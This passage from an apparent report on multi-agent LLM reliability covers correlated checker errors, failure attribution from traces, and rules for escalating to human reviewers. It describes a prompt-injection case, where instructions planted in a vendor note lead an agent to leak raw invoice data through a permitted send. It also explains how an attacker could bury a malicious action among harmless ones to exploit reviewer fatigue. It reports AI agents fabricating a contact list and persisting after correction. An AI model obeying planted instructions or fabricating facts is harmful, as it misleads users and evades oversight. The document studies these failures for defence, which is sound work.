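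Very weak models don't benefit much either. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on agents that work in sequence, reports that only models above a certain level of performance can run such a team effectively. Capable models may form a hierarchy without being told to. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a team with only messaging tools settled into two tiers while writing computer-checkable mathematics, with about a dozen helpers leading the others. The same model's team did not form a hierarchy on a knowledge-base task.

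None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much accuracy a hierarchy still adds for them. I think the trend suggests a shrinking benefit, at least for tasks that one model can process at once.

Limiting what each agent can do and recording its work are reasons to use a hierarchy even if it doesn't improve accuracy. One agent can read outside letters, which may contain planted instructions, while another drafts orders. Software can inspect and record the work at each handoff between them.

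### Why similar checkers miss the same errors

A repair rate of 90% assumes that the checker can see what the worker missed. Anchan and Sen allow for shared causes by lowering the rate from d to d(1 − s), where s is the proportion of the worker's errors that have a cause that also keeps the checker from seeing them. Their estimate is still somewhat optimistic because they assume that the checker never makes a correct result wrong.

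In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

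If two judges each err on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. With s = 0.6, Anchan and Sen's formula lowers the repair rate from 90% to 36% and the share of 100-step tasks that succeed from 90% to about 53%. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a dose, so the true loss in a hospital could be smaller or larger.

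Correlation also weakens a vote. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These numbers measure the statistical evidence in the votes and don't predict the majority's accuracy.

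Using a checker from another company may not reduce shared errors much. Among the leading models, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, regardless of developer. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models where two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

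A checker that makes different mistakes from the model it checks is useful only if it is also accurate enough. Leading models shared far fewer errors with the small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The majority vote of a mixed group of eleven judges was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Kim and colleagues found a similar drop in centralised teams, where mixing models lowered scores by an average of 12.6 percentage points compared with using the stronger model throughout.

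Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with models built for judging, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised judge. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters. Hossain and colleagues tested their result by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which hardly changed the correlation, but random flips don't imitate a systematic mistake by the people who wrote the labels.

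Agents can also become more alike by talking to each other. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, five copies of a small Llama model debated exam questions for three rounds. They ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

Another test divided the evidence about four candidates among five agents. The facts they all saw favoured a wrong candidate, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. After debating, the agents chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing, while a single agent with all the evidence did so 92.5% of the time. An agent whose four colleagues shared its wrong choice abandoned that choice only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.0% when their messages were replaced with messages from unrelated questions. A larger model might be less swayed by its colleagues,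 but the results are a reason to avoid giving each agent only part of the chart.

Before adding more checkers, a hospital could run the small pilot proposed in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) to estimate how many of its agents contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would help. The pilot would need realistic cases with known answers, including some that the worker gets wrong.

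### Catalogues of failure modes

Several lists of how teams of agents fail include shared errors. The best known, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, has fourteen failure modes in three groups. System-design failures come from faulty roles or instructions. In inter-agent misalignment, agents misunderstand each other, withhold information or drift from the task. In task-verification failures, nobody properly checks the result. *Avalon-M1* reports that a taxonomy of this kind is based on more than 1,600 traces.

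Reid and colleagues listed six failure modes in their 2025 report, with invented examples from business and public services:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents accept an earlier agent's error as fact | A forecasting agent reads 10.5K as 105K, and others buy materials and book lorries for ten times the real demand |
| Communication failure | Agents understand the same message differently | One agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and another tells residents to use power normally |
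| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a view instead of testing it | A panel adopts the first agent's marketing plan and ignores better options |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents fail to anticipate what others know or will do | One agent orders extra stock while another raises prices so far that demand disappears |
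| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the expense of the shared goal | Departments' agents reach a compromise on a deadline that suits nobody |

A 2026 report describes monoculture and conformity as two ways false consensus can arise. It also describes context leakage, in which one person's data appears in work for another, and shared-understanding drift, in which a team's common beliefs gradually diverge from the facts.

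A real case of drift occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. A Claude Sonnet agent then created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The team's mix of models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading.

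These catalogues are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting how often a particular system will fail. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which miscoordination between agents caused about a third of failures, but that share depends on which systems the study covered. They also report that later agents in a pipeline of planner, executor and critic corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

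Their main remedy for bad handoffs is a form with fixed fields in place of free text. An empty field for the patient's weight would stop the dosing agent and prompt a question, but a field containing 85 would not, even if that number were wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all the agents have the same evidence, discussion between them cannot add information about the right answer, though it may help them use what they have. A checker could notice a conflict if the chart also contained a weight of 58 kilograms from last month, but without such a record someone has to weigh the patient.

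## Recording every step and finding where an error began

Suppose a nurse weighs the patient on the patient's second day in hospital and reads 58 kilograms. Staff now know that the doses have been too high, but not how 85 got into the order. Someone may have typed it into the chart, the record agent may have misread the chart, or the agent may have copied the number from another patient's letter. The signed order looks the same in all three cases, but staff can tell them apart if the trace contains both what the record agent received and what it passed on.

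### What a useful trace contains

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected unusually complete traces of 220 failed runs and named the collection TraceElephant. They put a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request, response and tool call, so they didn't have to change the agents themselves. Their format has no separate field for the model version and none for what a person did. With those two added, the trace of the medication order could look like this:

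| Field | In the medication system | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The intent statement, word for word | What the physician asked for |
| Configuration | The list of agents, with their instructions, tools and limits | How the hospital had set up the system that day |
| Agent identity and step number | Dosing agent, step 14 | Who acted, and in what order |
| Model version | The exact version that produced this step | Whether behaviour changed after an update |
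| Input | Everything the model received, including the weight and the kidney test | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
| Output | The proposed dose and the message to the orchestrator | What the next agent had to work with |
| Tool calls | The numbers entered in the calculator, its result, and whether it ran properly | Whether the tool was faulty or the agent misused it |
| Human actions | What the physician saw, changed and signed | What she could have noticed |

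The record should include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. If a dosing agent ignores a kidney test, its output may be identical to that of an agent that never received the test, and the two faults need different remedies. Inputs are easy to leave out because the outputs alone read like a complete conversation.

To measure how much the missing fields matter, Chen and colleagues had a language model search the traces for the step that caused each failure. It found the right step in 30% of cases with everything available, 19% without the inputs, 23% without the configuration, and 17% without either.

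### Three uses for the same record

A hospital might use a trace to stop an error before the patient gets the dose, to repair the system afterwards, or to decide who was responsible, and each use requires something different from the trace.

Stopping an error requires examining the trace while the agents are still working, when nobody knows the right answer. Software can look for a missing kidney test or two different weights for the same patient, but it can't compare the dose with a correct one. Repair can wait until after the failure, when someone usually knows what the dose should have been. An engineer can also use a rough location, because checking three suspicious steps is much faster than checking fifty.

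Assigning responsibility is the most demanding use of these records. A wrong accusation does harm, and responsibility depends on who had a duty to check, which can't be determined from a list of events. Most of the research is about repair, and its methods start from a run that someone has already identified as a failure.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, shows that finding where an error began can be simple when the right answer is known. Three agents handle a multiple-choice question in turn. The planner proposes an answer, the executor sees that answer and then solves the question, and the critic sees both answers and gives the final one.

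Let y be the right answer, and let P, E and C be the answers of the planner, executor and critic. The system records four kinds of change:

- Executor repair: P ≠ y and E = y.
- Executor harm: P = y and E ≠ y.
- Critic repair: E ≠ y and C = y.
- Critic harm: E = y and C ≠ y.

If the critic's output is correct, the rule assigns no blame. If the critic's output is wrong but the executor's was right, the rule assigns blame to the critic. If both were wrong but the planner's output was right, it assigns blame to the executor. If all three were wrong, it assigns blame to the planner.

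Suppose the question is how often the 74-year-old patient should receive her antibiotic, and the right answer is every 24 hours. A short trace might run as follows:

1. The planner answers "every 12 hours", the usual interval. This is a planner error.
2. The executor takes her poor kidney function into account and answers "every 24 hours". This is an executor repair.
3. The critic changes the answer back to "every 12 hours". This is a critic harm.

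The rule attributes the failure to the critic, because the executor had the right answer and the critic made it wrong. If the executor had kept the 12 hours and the critic had approved them, the rule would have attributed the failure to the planner alone. It never counts a missed error against the critic. Barrak concludes that most failures the pipeline can't recover from begin with the planner, but this result is partly due to the rule, which attributes failures to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong.

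Barrak ran the pipeline with eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 127 programming questions (PythonIO), 283 logic questions (LogiQA) and 263 exam questions (AGIEval). The paper lists the Claude version as 3.5 Sonnet in one part and Sonnet 4 in others. Recording the version automatically would help avoid such inconsistencies.

Each combination ran once as a simple chain and once with defined roles, structured handoffs and records. The structured version did better in 17 of the 24 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in two. The largest gain was 36.22 percentage points, for three copies of Claude on the programming questions. The largest loss was 2.28 points, on the exam questions, with GPT-4o as executor between two copies of Claude.

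Recording an answer doesn't change it, so the gains must come from something else in the structured version. For the largest gain, a different prompt or answer format is a more likely explanation than the handoffs between agents. Claude answered 54% of the programming questions correctly when working alone, but about 96% of its first answers as planner were right, before any other agent had seen them. The full pipeline reached 97.64%, so the handoffs can't explain much of the gain.

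The exam-question result for three copies of GPT-4o is better evidence that handoffs can help. About 60% of GPT-4o's first answers as planner were right. Accuracy was 77.19% with the structured pipeline and 57.41% with the simple chain.

Gemini alone did nearly as well as the best pipelines:

| Benchmark | Gemini alone | Best simple chain | Best structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 92.40% | 91.63% | 93.54% |
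| PythonIO | 99.21% | 99.21% | 99.21% |
| LogiQA | 84.45% | 82.75% | 85.16% |

The best structured pipeline correctly answered three more exam questions and two more logic questions than Gemini did alone. Barrak estimates that structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model runs. The extra accuracy hardly justifies that expense, so a hospital would have to want a record of every step for its own sake.

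The published repair and harm rates are easy to misread. Barrak describes them as covering all the experiments, but they all match whole numbers of cases from the exam questions alone, counting right and wrong answers together. Claude's repair rate as executor, 10.01%, matches 79 repairs in 789 cases. If each planner erred equally often in every combination, Claude received about 160 wrong answers and corrected roughly half of them. That proportion is the repair rate that the compounding formula needs. Claude changed only two right answers to wrong ones. About two-thirds of the errors it received came from GPT-4o, a much weaker planner on these questions, so the result depends on the planner as well as on Claude.

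The rule's main limitation is that it needs the correct answer, y, which a hospital using agents to work out a dose wouldn't have beforehand. Barrak acknowledges this and suggests substitutes such as a verifying agent, unit tests or checking whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly. These can help, but none guarantees the right answer.

### How well models find the step that caused a failure

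Outside multiple-choice tests, most steps have no single right answer to check against. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a language model can read a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems.

One definition calls an agent's mistake decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that mistake corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition also assumes that after the correction, all later actions are correct too. Taken literally, this makes the earliest mistake in a run decisive almost automatically, even if another agent fixed it and something else caused the failure.

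Three experts judged from the logs whether correcting a step would have prevented each failure, but nobody reran the failures to test this. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step where the error began.

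TraceElephant gave models more information. With full traces and the right answer to the task, a model that could search the trace identified the agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Letting the model replay parts of the run raised these figures to 66.7% and 33.3%. The model found the right step in only six more of the 220 failures with replay, so replay may be useful, but this test is weak evidence for it. Without the right answer, accuracy fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps (27.6% with replay).

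Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The model found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Yet most of the system's failures began early, when the orchestrator was planning and assigning work.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activations contain information about the failing step that is missing from its answers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, on runs where the failing step was known. For one small Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6% of short test runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model. They then used an intervention called grafting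 to strengthen the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the step and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised the accuracy of Qwen's answers to 30.2%.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models encode which step failed but don't state it. However, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled failures and the models were not. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that used only word and character patterns, without a language model, and it found the failing step in 37.5% of Who&When's short runs. The test splits differ, but the result suggests that labelled training accounts for a good part of the probe's success. The grafting result is better evidence that the models encode the step, although the researchers also used labelled runs to choose which parts of the model to connect.

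The same study tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, by asking them directly where the error began. They found the step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. The percentages imply only 28 long test runs, so the range for long runs is rough.

Better methods have also helped older models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model traces information backwards from the failure, then forwards to mark where each error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying without progress. The model then considers up to four candidate steps and judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Using only GPT-4o, and without being given the right answer, the method found half of the steps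 where errors began in short runs.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also starts from the final answer, but uses fixed rules to follow handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in the trace. In the hospital, such a search could connect every step in which "85 kilograms" appears. The model then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports later scores on TraceElephant, where one system was best at identifying the agent at fault and another at identifying the step where the error began.

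| Failures | Did the model get the right answer? | Agent found | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs, May 2025 | In half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, April 2026 | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant with replay, April 2026 | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short runs, October 2026 | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, long runs, October 2026 | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
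| TraceElephant, best later scores, October 2026 | Not stated | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| Who&When, all runs, November 2026 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, runs averaging 156 steps, November 2026 | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Results have clearly improved since May 2025, even though the rows differ in models and conditions. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Long runs remain difficult. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures, Luo and colleagues' method missed the labelled step by about 35 steps on average.

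Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. Duan and colleagues' program found the step where the error began in 88.5% of runs with an error inserted by researchers, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant. It was right 49.0% of the time on planted errors in agent frameworks it hadn't trained on, slightly less often than if it had always chosen the last step (49.4%).

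A shortlist is a more realistic goal. In the short Who&When runs, the program's top three steps included the labelled one 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for three random steps. That could save an engineer a lot of reading. But Luo and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown that their method's findings lead to successful repairs. Testing this would require correcting the step and running the task again.

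### Why the labels are uncertain too

Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements with the people who labelled the runs. *DoVer* (2025) identifies uncertain labels as a major reason for low scores on Who&When. Labels can be uncertain because a run may contain several attempts at the same task, each with its own error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as useful information about an ambiguous failure.

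Wang, Wang and colleagues' *DCFA* (2026) describes an error that passed from one agent to the next. Three agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution based on them, and the system answered "k", but the correct character was a backtick.

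Wang, Wang and colleagues choose step 12 as decisive because they judge that correcting it would reduce the failure most. Someone trying to improve the system might choose step 8, since complete definitions could have prevented the guess. A third person might blame the orchestrator for failing to check. All three would agree on what happened, so a more detailed trace wouldn't necessarily resolve their disagreement.

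### When the checker is a person

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, TraceElephant assigns the failure to the checker, because the failure was still avoidable until the checker missed the error.

This gives very different results from Barrak's rule. In the three-agent pipeline, suppose the critic's job is to catch any wrong answer, and that it has the information to do so:

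| Planner | Executor | Critic | Barrak's rule blames | TraceElephant's definition blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic | Critic |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic | Critic |

Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a last checker with a broad enough duty gets the blame for every failure. They wrote the definition for software components, where this can be useful because an engineer can replace a verifying agent that keeps missing errors. In the medication system, however, the last checker is the physician. She can refuse to sign any order, so every bad order remains avoidable until she signs it.

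If the definition were applied to her without adjustment, her signature would be the decisive step in almost every failure that reached a patient. The hospital might then tell physicians to be more careful and leave a faulty record agent in place. Blaming her would also be unfair if the draft showed only a dose and she had no practical way to see the weight it was based on. Chen and colleagues' condition that the checker "is expected to detect such errors" is therefore crucial. Whether it applies to her depends on what was on her screen, how much time she had and how well people generally catch such errors.

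For each failure, the hospital could record where the wrong information entered, which checks should have caught it, and when it became too late to prevent harm. This would be better than looking for a single culprit. For the wrong weight, these might be the chart, the draft review and the moment the nurse gave the dose. An engineer would start with the chart, while an inquiry into responsibility would also consider who had a fair chance to stop the dose.

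Automated attribution shouldn't decide that inquiry. Even when given full traces and the right answer, the model in the TraceElephant tests named the wrong agent about a third of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues call their own method a diagnostic aid rather than an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability, and warn that relying on it without human oversight could lead people to misjudge responsibility.

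### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. This text is useful evidence of why an agent acted, but it may be incomplete. For example, the dosing agent might write that it chose a longer interval because the patient's kidneys work poorly. This shows what the agent had taken from the chart, and it becomes part of the input for what the agent writes next. The agent may also have been influenced by something it didn't mention, such as a usual dose that appeared earlier in its instructions.

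The results of Zheng, Wu and colleagues give some reason for caution. If a model can hold information about a failing step that its written output omits, that output is an incomplete account of what affects the model. But they studied models that judge other agents' failures, so their results don't show how often an acting agent's reasoning is misleading.

It also matters whether the agent wrote the text before or after it acted. Earlier reasoning may have influenced the action, unlike a later explanation such as the agent's "confession" in the PocketOS case.

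A hospital can test an agent's stated reason by experiment. An engineer could replay the dosing agent's step, changing only the kidney test from poor to normal, and see whether the proposed interval changes. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the engineer should run both versions several times. If the interval is the same with either test result, the agent probably didn't choose it because of the patient's kidneys, even if it said so. This experiment requires the complete input and the same model version, so recording those two fields is more useful than recording a longer explanation from the agent. Chen and colleagues similarly consider the missing context of each decision a bigger gap in earlier datasets than missing reasoning text.

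### What the hospital can expect from traceability

With a complete trace, an engineer could follow the number 85 back from the signed order to the calculator, then to the record agent's message, and then to the text the agent had read. If that text contained 58, the record agent made the mistake, and the hospital could search for other orders that the same version of the agent had prepared. If it contained 85, the agents copied the number correctly, and the engineer would have to check the people and devices that had entered data in the chart.

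The trace wouldn't have shown that 85 was wrong. The hospital found out when a nurse weighed the patient, who had already received several doses. A trace can help stop an error only if something checks it against another source before the order goes out.

Calling a system "traceable" should mean that someone can reconstruct what each agent received and did. Traceability doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an error, find its cause or agree about who should be held responsible. A hospital can test traceability by choosing old orders at random and asking staff to work out where each number came from. It could also plant errors in practice cases and see whether staff can find them, though real errors will probably be harder to find. The traces will contain much of each patient's chart, so they need the same protection as the chart.

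## Deciding when an agent must stop and call a person

The physician signs every order in the medication system, but only after the agents have finished, and the draft may not show her the patient weight used to calculate the dose. An agent could stop earlier and ask someone to confirm the weight. But if it asked about every number, people would soon answer without checking, so the hospital has to decide which cases justify a call.

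### Six triggers

A designer can make an agent call a person under any of six conditions:

- Low confidence: the agent estimates that its answer may well be wrong.
- High stakes: a mistake could cause severe harm, even if a mistake is unlikely.
- Irreversibility: nobody could undo the action.
- Disagreement: two agents, or an agent and the dosing software, reach different results.
- Unclear intent: the request leaves open a choice that belongs to the physician, such as how to weigh speed against the risk of bleeding.
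- Accumulation: each step is permitted, but together the steps cross a limit. For example, two painkiller orders may each be within the daily maximum for an ingredient they share, while their total exceeds it.

Low confidence is probably the weakest trigger for escalating to a person, because models often misjudge their own accuracy. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also had different thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when its accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when its accuracy was 91%.

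Telling GPT-5-mini how serious errors would be and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. But the prompt also included how accurate a prediction was likely to be, which a dosing agent wouldn't have. Larger models weren't consistently better at judging their own accuracy than smaller ones from the same family. A hospital should therefore measure how often its agent is right in each type of case instead of relying on the agent's own estimate.

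*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies agents that hand a task to a stronger model partway through. It shows mathematically that the avoidable loss depends on how accurately the agent estimates its chance of success. The most harmful cases are those where the agent is confidently wrong. The wrong weight would produce such a case, and the agents wouldn't disagree about it because they would all read the same number. Even under TAO's rule that one agent's flag is enough to request escalation, at least one agent has to notice a problem.

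Stakes and irreversibility are more dependable criteria for stopping because the hospital can assess them beforehand, without relying on the model. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three levels of oversight. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs an operator about medium-risk actions as it proceeds, and waits for approval before any high-risk or irreversible action.

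### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sorting single actions by risk can miss harm that builds up over several actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, and sending the file is forbidden only because the agent earlier copied the raw rows into it.

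The monitor records which sources each file came from. A new file's record includes the history of everything the agent read to make it, even sources the agent didn't copy from. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction and returns a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete, so missing evidence doesn't count as evidence of safety.

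Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested the monitor on two small models and had it block both violations and unknowns. In 120 attacked runs per model, unsafe effects fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor found 69 of 80 cumulative violations with the full record, but only 51 when part of it was missing.

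They also propose four principles for what a person should see when a case does need approval:

- Quote the user's original restriction.
- Show the exact action that will take place.
- State the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps.
- Link every statement to its evidence, and show any gaps.

In their study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who also saw the restriction and a full log in time order. Those who saw the same facts arranged by the four principles approved 24.2%. After adjustment, arranging the facts this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The study is therefore good evidence for showing people the history, but much weaker evidence for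 arranging it by the four principles. For the two painkillers, the request should at least show both orders and the total daily amount.

### A rule for when to call

Suppose an agent's result is wrong with probability p, and a wrong result that goes through causes a loss L. Without review, the expected loss is pL.

A review costs c in time and delay. The reviewer catches a wrong result with probability q, which is the catch rate, and catching it avoids the loss. The reviewer may also spoil a right result, with probability h, which causes a loss M. With a review, the expected loss is:

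c + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)hM

The call is worth making if this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides gives the rule:

p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·h·M

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs, including the harm it does. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a call:

p > (c + hM) / (qL + hM)

In the medication system, the physician signs every order anyway, so the orchestrator could use the rule to decide whether to call a pharmacist first. Here p is the chance that the draft is wrong and the physician would sign it. The following figures are invented. A call costs $10 of the pharmacist's time (c), and a wrong dose causes an average loss of $20,000 (L). The pharmacist catches 60% of wrong doses (q) and introduces errors into 1% of correct ones (h), at an average loss of $5,000 (M). With these figures,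 the orchestrator should call when p is above about 0.5%, or one order in 200.

| Invented case | Chance of error | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of the call | Call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order | 0.2% | 60% | $24 | $60 | No |
| The 74-year-old patient | 2% | 60% | $240 | $59 | Yes |
| The same patient, with an exhausted pharmacist | 2% | 10% | $40 | $59 | No |

About $50 of the $60 cost comes from correct doses that the pharmacist makes wrong. A hospital that counted only the pharmacist's time would call the pharmacist too often.

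The rule only compares a review with no review, so the last row doesn't mean that the order should go ahead. The hospital can also hold the order or find a rested pharmacist. A low catch rate in a dangerous case is a reason to improve the review.

Published rules make simpler assumptions about the reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume a perfect reviewer (q = 1 and h = 0), which reduces the rule to p > c/L. With the invented figures, that would justify a call once the error rate exceeded 0.05%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes a probability r that the result is still wrong after review, and recommends review when p > r + c/L. This matches the rule above if L = M and r = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)h.

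The hospital could estimate p from past orders, and q and h from practice orders with and without planted errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on moderating online content, calculates review costs from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and chooses the threshold using cases set aside for that purpose. Harm to a patient is much harder to express in money, but only the ratios between c, L and M matter. The hospital could instead ask how many minutes of a pharmacist's time it would spend to prevent one wrong dose.

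### Why more calls can catch fewer errors

The rule treats q as fixed, but a reviewer who gets more calls may catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents produce 400 results a day, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer who must check all 400 catches 15% of the errors, or 3. If the system sends only 40 results, 12 of them wrong, the reviewer has time to catch 60% of those errors, or about 7.

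This works only if the system selects the right cases. Forty results chosen at random would contain about two errors, and the reviewer would catch about one, which is fewer than they would catch by checking everything. At these catch rates, selection helps only if the 40 results include more than five of the 20 errors. The eight errors that the system never sends to the reviewer would also go through unless something else stopped them.

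Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the same effect for a coding agent. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer's catch rate is 100% for the first 25 reviews, 60% after 45, and 20% from 65 onward. Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a language model and some fixed rules had scored for risk.

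| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This curve comes from a formula Turan chose, not from observation, and Turan states plainly that the result follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The best shares in the table apply only to this set, where about two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. In a hospital where most orders are right, the best share would probably be far lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some direct evidence that reviewers get worse. It reports that testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

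In Turan's formula, an extra review affects only the cases that come after it. A pharmacist who could sort the day's orders and review the riskiest first would therefore lose nothing by adding routine ones at the end. Urgent orders arrive one at a time and can't wait to be sorted, so the number of calls to the pharmacist matters more for them.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalated 26% of routine actions blocked it until there were about 100 harmless actions.

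The timing of a call also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the expected time spent confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing an agent's work. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model is designed to save time and offers little evidence about missed errors, but the same reasoning applies to the wrong-weight example. Confirming the weight before the dosing agent starts takes one question and avoids having to repeat every later step if the weight is wrong.

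### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

Many guardrails label an action as either safe or unsafe, which gives them no good label for an action that is fine if the user wants it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to choose between three labels instead. Before each action, the model receives the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any recorded preferences of the user. Fourteen triggers define the labels:

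| Label | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Execute | The action only reads data; it makes one small, contained change; an earlier step has already settled what it applies to; or it is a routine edit that someone can reverse |
| Ask | A vital detail is missing; the requester's authority is unclear; a single action has major, irreversible effects; the target could be any of several items; or the action depends on a current state that nobody has checked |
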